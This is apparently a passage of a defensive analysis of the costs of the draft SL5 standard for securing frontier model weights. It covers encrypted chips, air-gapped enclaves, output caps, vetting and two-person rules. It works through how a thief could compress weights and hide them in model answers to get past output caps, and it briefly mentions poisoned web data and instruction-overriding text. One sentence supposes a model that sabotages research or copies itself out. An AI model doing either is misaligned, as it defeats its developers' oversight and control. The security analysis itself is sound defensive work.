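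The number of messages explains much of this. The chips pass corrections around a ring, and each chip encrypts and authenticates what it sends and decrypts and checks what it receives. With *n* chips and the corrections split into *k* exchanges, one round takes 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1) of these security operations. On four chips, ResNet-50, an image model with 5 exchanges, needs 60 operations per round, while GPT-2 XL, with 142 exchanges, needs 1,704.

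Splitting the corrections normally saves time, because the chips can send one piece while computing the next. Without protection, the exchanges took at most 2.6 per cent of GPT-2 XL's running time. Protection adds security work to every piece, and the chips can no longer finish that work while they compute. GPT-2 XL left little computing time to overlap with it, because memory limits allowed each chip to process only one example per round.

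Lee and colleagues cut the total security overhead by 90 per cent by changing one setting, which made each exchange about ten times larger and reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9. A protected round then took 1.62 times as long as an unprotected one on two chips and 3.03 times as long on four, so the four chips still lost two thirds of their output. Another training method, which stores only part of the model on each chip, took 21 per cent longer with protection on two chips.

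These multiples come from an emulation. Nvidia had not released drivers for protected training on several chips, so the team wrote its own encryption code and ran it on the chips' general computing units. They checked the emulation against a real protected H100, but only with a single chip, so they could not check the encrypted traffic between chips, which caused the huge slowdowns.

Protection slows training far less on real Blackwell hardware. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s, and protection raised the time from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. For a 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, the time rose from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds. These are slowdowns of 13 and 11 per cent, or losses of about 12 and 10 per cent of output. With a number format that simplifies the arithmetic, the slowdown was 24 per cent. The models and training methods differ from those in the 2025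 study, so better chips do not explain the whole gap. Still, a loss of 10 to 12 per cent of output is a far more credible estimate for protected training on one current server than a slowdown by a factor of three or eight.

No one has published a comparable figure for training across many servers, which is how developers train frontier models. A chip in protected mode cannot send data straight to the network card, so the data must pass through the host at each end over the slow encrypted path. Moving 10 gigabytes between chip and host, for example, takes 0.2 seconds over an unprotected link at 51.6 gigabytes per second and 1 second over an encrypted link at 10. Developers already offset some of this delay by computing while data moves, but a run that exchanges data often could lose far more than 12 per cent. A new standard called TDISP would bring the network card inside the protected area,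 so that the chip could send data to it directly. It depends on hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

### What these chips do not yet protect against

None of these figures is the overhead of SL5, because current chips fall short of the draft standard. On Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the host's main processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection also weakens the chip's. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to enforce both by itself, so that even complete control of the host would not expose the weights.

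Physical attack is the larger gap. Encryption protects data on the cables from tapping, but the weights have to be readable inside the chip during computation. At SL5, the compute cores and memory would need tamper protection that detects interference and might erase the data in response. Chip vendors currently don't promise protection against physical attacks. Lee and colleagues note that Nvidia also excludes side channels, which leak information indirectly through timing or power use, for example. The vendors' guarantees would not cover an attack by a state that recruits a technician or plants hardware in a data centre.

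A compromised host could also leak data by stringing together operations that the chip accepts individually. One solution is for the chip to check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the host processor. Another is to combine operations into larger units verified in advance. This might slow the chip only a little, since bundling commands already helps protected chips run faster, but engineers would have to spend time verifying the units.

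The benchmarks do not show that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it was secure and measured only its overhead, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security projects and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, listed separately, eighth. Tamper protection and chip-controlled isolation may not slow computation at all, or they may require new chips that arrive late and cost more. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

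### Machines that cannot share work

The draft standard divides a developer's computers into at least three pools that cannot freely share capacity. Systems that handle protected weights go into a weight enclave in a single building, with no direct network link to any other enclave. Research experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the air-gapped network. Anything that needs the internet runs outside that network.

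Large shared clusters are efficient because one team's busy periods coincide with another's quiet ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and two kinds of work. Protected work needs 70,000 chips half the time and 30,000 the other half, and ordinary work follows the reverse pattern. One shared pool would keep every chip busy. If the company splits the chips equally into two separate pools, one pool is always overloaded while the other has 20,000 idle chips, so only 80,000 are working at any moment.

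The loss falls to zero if the excess work can wait for the quiet period. Training runs and overnight experiments can wait, but customers and researchers who need a model to answer immediately cannot. The company could also move machines between pools, although a chip that has been used outside an enclave would presumably need to be inspected before it was moved into one.

Splitting a cluster also limits the size of the largest training run. If half of a 100,000-chip cluster is in the enclave, a run that could have used all of it takes about twice as long, even if every chip in both pools stays busy. Each pool also needs its own spare machines for breakdowns.

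### Dedicated machines and inspections

Some equipment would be used only for security. The draft requires all outside data to be held in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, while automated tools scan it for hidden attacks. This applies to text, code, images, audio and video, so a developer that trains on vast amounts of web data would need a large screening operation, which would use compute on top of that used to monitor AI agents.

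Protected mode also disables some tools engineers use to make programs faster. Nvidia's profiling software, which shows how long each operation takes, stops tracing the chip's work because precise timings could reveal secrets. A developer would probably keep a few unprotected machines for tuning with unimportant models, and accept that some problems appear only in protected mode.

Security checks would also delay the use of new chips. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the memory isolation blocks the host and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Critical hardware would also need a physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The draft contains no estimate of how long these checks take. If a whole delivery waited two weeks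 and the chips had a useful life of four years, the owner would lose about 1 per cent of the chips' working time. With the same four-year life, each week of delay would waste about $144 million of the $30 billion of computing hardware that Epoch AI estimates for a one-gigawatt site. Both figures are illustrative, and they probably understate the loss, because chips are most valuable when they are new. Developers would also pay for inspections more often if they replaced hardware more often, as RAND recommends for protecting secrets at its upper security levels.

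### What remains of 100,000 chips

The losses combine in one formula:

usable compute = total compute × (1 − overhead) × (utilisation when split ÷ utilisation when pooled)

Overhead is the share of unprotected output lost to protection. If a job takes *s* times as long with protection, the overhead is 1 − 1/*s*, so a job that takes 1.13 times as long has an overhead of about 12 per cent, and one that takes 3.03 times as long has an overhead of about 67 per cent. Utilisation is the share of time that chips spend on useful work. The overheads in the table are rounded from the Blackwell measurements. The utilisation figures, 80 per cent in one shared pool and 72 per cent after splitting, are assumptions.

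| Use of the chips | Overhead | Split ÷ pooled utilisation | Usable chips out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned inference, one pool | 3% | 80 ÷ 80 = 1.0 | 97,000 |
| Well-tuned inference, split pools | 3% | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9 | 87,300 |
| Training, split pools | 12% | 0.9 | 79,200 |
| Untuned inference, split pools | 35% | 0.9 | 58,500 |

A company would rarely protect every chip. If only 30,000 of the 100,000 are in the enclave and all of them are training, the average overhead from encryption falls to 3.6 per cent, or 3,600 chips, because the other 70,000 lose nothing to it. Splitting the chips still causes idle time in both groups, which takes away the equivalent of another 9,600 and leaves about 86,800 usable. Better scheduling would therefore recover more capacity than faster encryption.

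Lost compute can easily cost more than the extra spending on a secure building. In the training case, 20.8 per cent of the chips' capacity is lost. On $30 billion of hardware, that is $6.2 billion, or about $1.6 billion a year over four years, whereas a 30 per cent premium on the building came to $280 million a year. If the company could keep its separate pools as busy as a shared one, the yearly loss would drop to $900 million, still about three times the building premium.

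## Working behind an air gap and a cap on outgoing data

The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe in version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard divides chips into separate pools, which leaves many of them idle. It also limits how much data can leave the protected machines. A developer that adopts it can still do research, but would find it very hard to sell its best model or to train one model in several places.

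### A network inside a network

The outer layer is the air-gapped network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses protected models. It can cover several cities, with encrypted links joining data centres and offices.

Work that needs direct access to the weights has to happen in the weight enclaves inside this network. It consists of training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), inference (running the model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying the computations inside a model). The wider network hosts everything else, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves and any models the developer considers less dangerous.

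Suppose a researcher in a guarded San Francisco office asks a protected model a question. The question travels over an encrypted link to the enclave in the data centre. The model answers there, and its answer leaves through a device that limits the number of bytes sent per second. The researcher can use the model without being able to open the file that holds its weights.

Enclaves have no direct link to one another, so small amounts of data pass between them through the wider network, subject to the cap, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one "facility" but do not define the word. They mention enclave traffic between buildings, so a campus might count as one facility. The calculations below use the stricter reading, which confines each enclave to one building.

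### How long it takes to copy a model

The cap on outgoing data depends on one division:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Hardware enforces the cap on outgoing data, so the limit holds even if an attacker secretly controls the software inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to monitor traffic for hidden data, but the cap is meant for cases where monitoring fails.

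They leave the size of the cap open. As an illustration, suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the developer wants copying them out to take at least two years. The cap is then about 32 kilobytes per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second, shared among everyone who uses the model.

In 2024, RAND put the SL5 limit at 50 gigabytes a month for all data leaving the isolated network, including on discs and paper. This averages about 19 kilobytes per second, so the same 2 terabytes would take 40 months.

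An SL5 attacker could spend two years copying the model, since by definition it can work on one operation for years. The cap is still useful because the stolen model would be out of date by the time the copy was complete. The cap protects less if the developer keeps improving the same underlying model, since pieces copied a year apart might still be worth assembling.

A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression is limited to about fourfold because the model must stay fast to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold. After repair, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent lower than the original's. The repair took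 a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 per cent of what the original model needed.

The table applies this to the 2-terabyte example. The ratios come from Brown and colleagues, and the times and rates are illustrative.

| Compression | Data to move | Time at 32 kilobytes per second | Cap that restores two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 2 years | 8,000 tokens per second |
| 4-fold | 500 gigabytes | 6 months | 2,000 tokens per second |
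| 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 46 days | 500 tokens per second |
| 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 7 days | 80 tokens per second |

The 16-fold row is based on a measurement of a very small model, and the evidence for the 100-fold row is even weaker. Brown and colleagues infer the higher ratios partly from how little compression changed the numbers in a 70-billion-weight model, which does not show that the repaired model would work well. But they also found signs that larger models compress better. A careful developer would probably set its cap on the assumption that a thief can compress the weights at least 16-fold, unless it already stores them in compressed form, which would leave a thief less to gain from compressing them further.

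Compression also reduces the chance of catching the thief. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a hypothetical 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 180 days succeeds 16 per cent of the time. After 16-fold compression, it takes about 11 days and succeeds 89 per cent of the time.

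### Research use under the cap

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind, since the cap leaves ample room for some uses and severely restricts others.

People reading text use very little of the outgoing data cap. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 6,700 tokens. At that rate, a cap of 8,000 tokens per second would serve about 100,000 people, and the stricter cap of 500 would serve about 6,000. Either would be enough for a developer's own staff.

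AI agents are harder to accommodate. If a company ran 10,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens per second, their combined output of 500,000 tokens per second would be about 63 times the looser cap. Only about 1.6% of those tokens could leave the enclave, or 0.1% under the stricter cap. Automated research is the main purpose of the SL5 network, so the limit would probably constrain developers more as agents did more of the work.

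Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave can delete the model's private reasoning and pass on only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. A protected model can also write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to less capable models in the wider network, though this means a weaker model writes the code. Alternatively, the developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, where stricter rules on running code apply.

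Interpretability researchers would have to run their analysis inside the enclave and take out only charts and summaries. If a model produces 10,000 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number, the data from one layer comes to 20 kilobytes per token. Even the looser cap would then let out fewer than two tokens' worth per second.

The cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A 100-page document contains roughly 300 kilobytes of text and could be sent out under it in about ten seconds, and employees can also reveal secrets in conversation, without using the network.

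### Selling access to customers

The draft forbids public-facing systems on the protected network, so a developer cannot serve outside users from it. It also treats a model's outputs as something to protect, because a rival can use them to train an imitation.

Even without that ban, the cap would leave little to sell. At 8,000 tokens per second, a service could send out about 250 billion tokens a year. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would bring in $2.5 million, less than a tenth of the $30 million a year that guards cost in the earlier one-gigawatt example. Charging customers for hidden reasoning too could multiply the income several times, but it would still be tiny for a company that spends billions on chips.

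A mass-market service needs to send out far more data. A company that sent out a trillion tokens a day from behind a single boundary would average about 46 megabytes per second. That is nearly 1,500 times the looser cap, and enough to carry out the whole 2-terabyte model in 12 hours.

The company can reduce the traffic through each boundary. Each row of the next table adds one change to the rows above it. All figures are illustrative.

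| Change | Traffic from one enclave | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave sends everything | 46 megabytes per second | 12 hours |
| Nine tenths of the tokens are reasoning, which stays inside | 4.6 megabytes per second | 5 days |
| Each token leaves as an 18-bit number, not 4 bytes of text | 2.6 megabytes per second | 9 days |
| Ten enclaves share the work | 0.26 megabytes per second | 89 days |
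| The thief compresses the weights 16-fold | 0.26 megabytes per second | 6 days |

Separate enclaves are the weakest of these changes. Each one holds its own copy of the weights, so an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and have the full set in about nine days without compression. Ten enclaves also need ten sets of guards and inspections.

However, these times assume that the thief can turn the whole outgoing stream into stolen weights. Customers would then receive nonsense, and somebody would notice. Brown and colleagues consider a quieter thief, who has broken into the server and hides pieces of the model in the answers to accounts that he controls. The time then depends on the number of accounts, the data each receives and the share of each answer that can hide something:

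days = size of the compressed weights ÷ (data per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

For example, a thief with 10,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes, could collect 30 megabytes a day by hiding data in a tenth of that text. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take more than 11 years, even after 16-fold compression. If each account also received a one-megabyte image a day, the time would fall to about four months. Large business customers receive much more than ten pages a day, so a thief posing as a few of them could go faster.

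A developer could also check the model's answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to monitor them and bound how much a compromised server can hide there. If such a check limited a thief to 1 per cent of a 46-megabyte stream, copying uncompressed weights would take 50 days instead of 12 hours. With 16-fold compression, it would take about three days.

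Defences of this kind could make a public service much safer, but they protect less than SL5 is meant to. Brown and colleagues assume in their calculation that the thief cannot carry a drive out of the building and that inspectors on the network check every outgoing message. An SL5 attacker can recruit staff and may also break into the inspection system. The hardware cap does not depend on anyone recognising the theft, but a company has to give up the cap to reach a mass market.

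RAND judged in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. RAND's August 2026 report on inference data centres is more optimistic about sites that run finished models, but it envisages limited connections and special uses, so it does not overturn the earlier finding for models sold to the mass market. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts still think today's commercial products cannot defend internet-connected systems against states. Its wording is close to RAND's, so this may not be an independent judgement.

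Protecting only the sites where models are trained leaves the weights exposed, because servers need the weights to answer customers and every inference site therefore holds a copy. RAND notes that weights remain vulnerable if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, however good the rest of the security is. If a developer pays for a guarded training enclave but serves the same model from a dozen ordinary data centres, the weights are still easier to steal from any of those centres.

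Developers can answer this by choosing which models to sell. Under the draft, each company decides which of its models need SL5 protection, so it could keep its most capable model for its own research and sell an older or smaller one from ordinary sites. The income lost by holding back the better model would be small if customers were content with the weaker one, and large if rivals were selling something better.

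RAND proposes another approach that would let a company sell the protected model itself. The weights would sit inside a sealed, tamper-proof device that can run or fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. Banks and internet authorities already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but a key is tiny, while a frontier model is spread over many chips. In 2024, RAND knew of no working version for AI. The unsolved problems it listed include how to copy weights safely between devices when demand grows, and how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from many of the model's answers. Such devices could remove most of the conflict between SL5 and sales, but developers can't yet estimate what they would cost.

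### Training in more than one place

A company that cannot get enough power at one site may want to train a single model across several. The chips have to exchange their corrections to the model regularly, and a full set of corrections to a 2-terabyte model can be about 2 terabytes, which would take two years to send at 32 kilobytes per second.

Couriers could carry drives between the sites much faster than that. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which each site trains its own copy of the model by reinforcement learning (practising tasks and learning from the scores) and the sites combine their corrections once a day. They would combine them 90 times in a 90-day run, whereas a single site that updated the model every ten seconds would make about 780,000 updates. The copies would therefore drift a long way apart between deliveries, and the draft contains no evidence that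 the combined model would be as good as one trained at a single site.

RAND's 2024 rules would be even harder to work with. Removable storage must hold no more than 1% of the full weights, and the 50-gigabyte monthly limit includes data carried out by hand. A single 2-terabyte set of corrections is 40 times that limit. Only the sealed devices could move full weights, and they do not yet exist.

The flagship model takes longer to train when the run cannot be spread across sites, just as it does with separate pools. With 50,000 chips at each of three sites, a run that would take three months on all 150,000 takes nine at a single site. The other two sites can do different work, but the company gets its flagship six months later. It can avoid the delay by building one very large site, if it can find the land and electricity.

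Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they say new evidence could change the requirement. A looser rule on links, or a definition of "facility" that covers a whole campus, would make large training runs much easier. Until these questions are settled, a developer that builds protected sites far apart risks being unable to use them together.

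### Letting outside data in

The cap applies only to data that leaves an enclave, but incoming data can carry an attack. An attacker might plant text on the web that gives a hidden behaviour to a model trained on it. Other text can make a finished model ignore its instructions, or mislead an AI system that reviews code for security flaws. An air gap does not stop these attacks if the developer copies the text across it.

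The draft relies on the staging area and its automated scans for defence. Anything the scans flag goes into quarantine, where people decide whether to release it. Thiergart and colleagues want stricter thresholds for training data and for the code that runs the infrastructure. Developers would also record which version of the detector screened each item, so they can screen it again when the tools improve. They would therefore use more compute to rescreen data they already hold.

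Human review could require many staff. Suppose a company brings in 10 trillion tokens of training text and its tools wrongly flag one token in a thousand. Reviewers would have to read 10 billion harmless tokens, or about 7.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, this would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, if it is large enough to show whether the tools work. Most of the flagged text would then either stay in quarantine or go through without anyone reading it.

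All this screening might miss the attacks that matter most. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and ask developers to pay for research into better ones. The two papers they cite for this claim are from 2018, before current language models, so they are weak evidence about today's detectors. Still, a state that can test its planted text against copies of the same detectors has an obvious advantage. Developers cannot currently buy a reliable defence, so they would have to budget for research with no guaranteed result as well as for screening.

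The delay also slows ordinary research, because anyone who needs a new software library or a recent paper has to wait for it to clear staging. A company that wants to train an agent to use live websites cannot do so inside the network. It would have to copy the sites and screen the copies, or train the agent outside with a model it is prepared to have stolen.

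## Rules for code, suppliers and staff

The air gap and the cap on outgoing data do not stop an attacker who already has a program, a component or an employee inside the protected network. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore sets rules for code, suppliers and staff. Most of the cost of these rules is salaries, not construction or chips. The draft contains no estimates of headcount or cost, so the staffing figures below are illustrative. They assume 1,750 working hours a year per employee and an annual cost of $400,000 for an engineer and $150,000 for a technician, escort or vetting officer.

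### Code that can reach the weights

The draft forbids running any program inside a weight enclave unless the company has explicitly approved it. An engineer writes the program elsewhere on the protected network. The company tests it against the kind of attack a state could mount, then signs it by attaching a cryptographic stamp that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If anyone alters the program afterwards, the stamp no longer matches. The AI chip checks the stamp before it runs anything, down to the small routines that carry out single mathematical operations.

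The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave. AI researchers often work in notebooks, where they type a line of code, look at the result and decide what to type next. In a notebook with access to the weights, one line could copy part of them. Under the ban, a researcher studying a model's inner workings has to write the whole analysis in advance, and get it tested and signed again after fixing any mistake.

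The rules outside the enclave are much looser. Developers may run code there that has not had a full human review, mainly so that a protected model can write research experiments and run them itself. Each experiment runs in a confined environment, a physical or virtual machine with few privileges.

The design reserves careful review for programs that can read the weights, because reviewing all code to that standard would take too many people. Suppose engineers change the enclave software 200 times a week, and testing and reviewing each change takes 20 hours. That work needs about 119 full-time reviewers. If researchers and AI agents in the wider network made 10,000 changes a week, the same standard would take about 5,900 reviewers, more than any developer could plausibly hire. A malicious experiment outside the enclave can still query the model, but it cannot open the weights file.

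This division protects weights much better than algorithmic secrets, because most research code is in the wider network with the unreviewed programs. If the confinement fails, a hostile experiment could read other programs' files. The model that wrote the experiment may also be the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

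A firm at SL3 has already done some of this work. In 2024, RAND recommended that code touching the weights at that level allow only simple kinds of access and use as little outside code as possible. At SL4, the remaining code has to be small enough for people to harden and review thoroughly, often by hand, which RAND says takes significantly more compromises on productivity than the lower levels. A company can set up testing and signing itself, but it depends on the chip manufacturer to make the chip refuse unsigned code without relying on the host computer, which may take years.

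### Rewriting outside software

RAND's rules on outside software become stricter with each level. An SL1 firm checks that a program has a good reputation, and an SL3 firm keeps an inventory of all its software. SL5 allows only software that the firm wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

Writing the software in-house removes the risk that a stranger who maintains a free library will plant a flaw in it, or lose control of it to someone who does. But a new program has few users to find its accidental flaws. RAND warned firms at SL1 that home-made security tools are more likely to add weaknesses than to fix known ones. That advice was for firms with small security budgets. A frontier developer can test much more, but it still cannot easily reproduce years of use by millions of people.

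Wide use doesn't guarantee that code is secure either. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. Attackers had reportedly exploited one flaw, Heartbleed, for months before it became public in 2014. Each flaw was an opening for attackers, but somebody also found and reported it. An in-house replacement might contain just as many, with only attackers looking hard for them.

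Replacing outside code is also expensive. Suppose the enclave depends on 2 million lines of it, and an engineer can write and test 10,000 lines a year. Rewriting everything would take 200 engineer-years and cost $80 million. If the enclave needs only a fifth of the code, the cost falls to $16 million. If annual upkeep takes 15 per cent of the original labour, the full version needs 30 permanent engineers and the smaller one needs six. Each additional engineer is also another person who could plant a flaw.

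Thiergart and colleagues are less strict than RAND about this. They call for custom development of critical components where the supplier risk is unacceptable, and want firms to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so they can maintain those components. AI tools that write and audit code could reduce the cost and the number of flaws.

Slow updates create a further risk, because many attackers use flaws that already have a fix. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released. RAND wants very frequent updates at SL3, but on the SL5 network every update from outside has to pass through the staging area, and updates to enclave software also need testing and signing. The checks that keep out malicious updates therefore leave known flaws open for longer, although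 the air gap makes those flaws harder to reach.

### Hardware makers and their suppliers

Developers would have to keep an inventory of suppliers that records what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical it is. Security terms in a supplier's contract would also have to bind its subcontractors. Under the draft, checks would cover the suppliers' own suppliers and the companies that supply those. If a developer has 200 direct suppliers, each with five suppliers that each have five of their own, it would have 6,200 companies to review, assuming none appears twice. At ten hours each per year, the reviews would take about 35 people.

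Suppliers' staff need checks too, because outside engineers who work on critical components receive a sensitivity level under the same scheme as employees. A developer can insist on these checks with a small contractor, but has much less power over a dominant chip maker. Where there is no alternative supplier, Thiergart and colleagues accept other protective measures instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that firms protecting secrets at the two highest levels may have to compartmentalise their supply chains, and advise firms that might need those levels to start planning supplier checks now.

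For supplier diversity, each link between sites uses two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware or key handling does not expose the traffic. Each device needs a matching one at the other end to decrypt, so a link takes four devices instead of two.

The devices work in a chain, so the link stops whenever one of them fails. If each device works 99.9 per cent of the time, a link with two devices is down for about 17.5 hours a year and a link with four for about 35. A backup path with another four devices would cut the 35 hours to about 8 minutes if failures are independent. Thiergart and colleagues leave the design of such backups open. The firm would also need spare parts, updates and trained staff for two product lines, and the draft repeats a NIST warning that the added complexity can lead to mistakes.

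### Five sensitivity levels

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Obligations on the employee | Checks by the company |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks, account audits; SenL-1 rescreened every 18 months |
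| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | More monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts the two-person rule for sensitive operations | Verified interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Also follows special handling rules and accepts restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, rescreening every 13 months |

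Staff at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for US government clearances. The company checks the answers using only sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Security, legal and human-resources staff run the monitoring together and can suspend someone's access. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy and background-check laws or Illinois's law on biometric data.

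The vetting workload depends mostly on how many people need interviews. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, 1,000 of them in the top two levels, and hires 1,000 people a year in the same proportions. A basic check takes 4 hours, a check with interviews takes 40, and each rescreening repeats the full check. To vet new hires and rescreen the lower levels every 18 months and the upper levels every 13, the company would need about 33 vetting staff. If everyone needed the top level of vetting, it would need about 107.

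The draft gives firms a reason to place many people in SenL-5, the top staff level. It describes SenL-5 as a role for custodians of the weights, but only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone, the physically secured area, without an escort. Every office with access to the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, so even a researcher who never handles weight files needs SenL-5 vetting or a SenL-5 escort to work there.

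Escorting researchers costs far more than vetting them. Suppose 500 SenL-3 researchers work in a Red Zone office that is open ten hours a day, 250 days a year, and one escort can watch ten of them. The company needs about 71 escorts, at $10.7 million a year. Raising all 500 researchers to SenL-5 takes about ten extra vetting staff, at $1.5 million. Most companies would choose vetting, and SenL-5, which is meant for a few custodians, would then include hundreds of people.

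This conflicts with the view of some of RAND's experts, who insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company sharply cuts the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposed giving staff narrow software interfaces to the weights, which ease the conflict between security and productivity. The draft has no level that allows unescorted entry to the building without authority over weights, though one would help in the same way.

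### Two people for every sensitive job

The draft requires two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The system enforces this, for example by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in Red Zones at all times.

A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, and staffing a pair of approvers takes about ten. A company that limited weight access to 30 people could keep three pairs on duty around the clock.

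The rule for Red Zones could cost nothing or double the number of technicians, depending on what "present" means. Suppose a data centre has six technicians on duty at all times, each working on a different machine.

| Reading of the rule | Technicians on duty | Employees | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 30 | None |
| Two cleared people somewhere in the same zone | 6 | 30 | None |
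| A second cleared person beside every technician | 12 | 60 | $4.5 million |

Under the strict reading, the firm could also keep its six technicians and have them work in pairs, but they would complete fewer repairs. If slower repairs kept an extra 0.5 per cent of a one-gigawatt site's chips out of service, the loss would be about $37.5 million a year, based on $30 billion of hardware that lasts four years. Hiring extra technicians would cost much less.

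Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation partly by the limits of private vetting, since a spy who passes the checks still cannot act alone. Dual authorisation protects less well against a state that recruits two people. If two of 30 custodians are spies, and one of the 435 possible pairs is drawn at random for each of three daily shifts, the spies would work together about 2.5 times a year. They could not choose when, but an SL5 attacker can wait. With fixed pairs, the chance of the spies being paired is only about 3 per cent, but if they were, they would work every shift together.

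### The size of the security staff

These examples add up to a rough headcount for one company with one protected site.

| Work | Employees | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reviewing enclave code | 119 | $47.6 million |
| Maintaining in-house software, smaller version | 6 | $2.4 million |
| Reviewing suppliers | 35 | $5.3 million |
| Vetting | 33 | $5.0 million |
| Escorts for 500 researchers | 71 | $10.7 million |
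| Second technicians | 30 | $4.5 million |
| Total | 294 | About $75 million |

With the 200 guards from the earlier building example, the total is 494 people and about $105 million a year. That is roughly 0.5 per cent of a hypothetical $20 billion research budget, and well below the $280 million a year that a 30 per cent premium on the building would cost. Code review is the largest item, and its cost grows in proportion to the number of changes, so a company that cannot limit changes to its enclave software would pay far more.

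Developers may find it harder to hire the right security staff than to pay them, since intelligence agencies and defence contractors presumably want the same people. RAND's SL3 calls for a security team with direct experience of state-backed hackers. At SL4, the team must also be able to find unknown software flaws on its own, know how intelligence agencies work and have the authority to refuse compromises on security. SL5 adds personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

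### Months for SL3, years for SL5

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is the best published guide to how long the lower security levels take to reach. It lists 262 controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders, covering 31 attack routes that they could feasibly use. RAND designed the controls for a company to introduce step by step within 6 to 12 months, which is an estimate rather than a record of how long any developer took.

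At that pace, a company would complete one or two controls every working day. If each took one engineer four weeks, the whole list would take about 24 engineer-years and cost about $9.6 million. The remaining work is probably smaller, since Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading developers were already moving into SL3.

SL5 takes much longer to prepare.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
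| All SL3 controls | 6 to 12 months | RAND's estimate |
| SL5 readiness | By 2028 or 2029, about two to four years after the March 2026 draft | SL5 Task Force target |
| New security features in AI chips | Years, with requests made during chip design | Judgement by Thiergart and colleagues |
| The most demanding secure buildings | Years | Judgement by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
| Switching on SL5 once ready | Within 6 months | SL5 Task Force target |

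The six-month figures for SL3 and SL5 are not directly comparable, because RAND counts from when a company begins work and the Task Force counts only after years of preparation.

The SL3 and SL5 lists both adapt the same NIST catalogue of security controls, so work on SL3 should count towards SL5. But the March draft covers only about 40 controls, those with long lead times, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud systems. A company that meets SL3 therefore cannot yet tell how many more controls SL5 would require.

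Measurements from a trial site might soon replace some of these estimates. The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers this year, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a call for applicants from a research training programme. The project includes benchmarking an air gap and testing physical components.

### Whether private vetting is enough

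Thiergart and colleagues call their five vetting levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they do not know whether these are strong enough for SL5. A private investigator can verify a degree or interview a former colleague, but has no lawful access to intelligence files that might link an applicant to a foreign service. If private vetting falls short, the draft suggests involving the government through contracts for classified work, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers.

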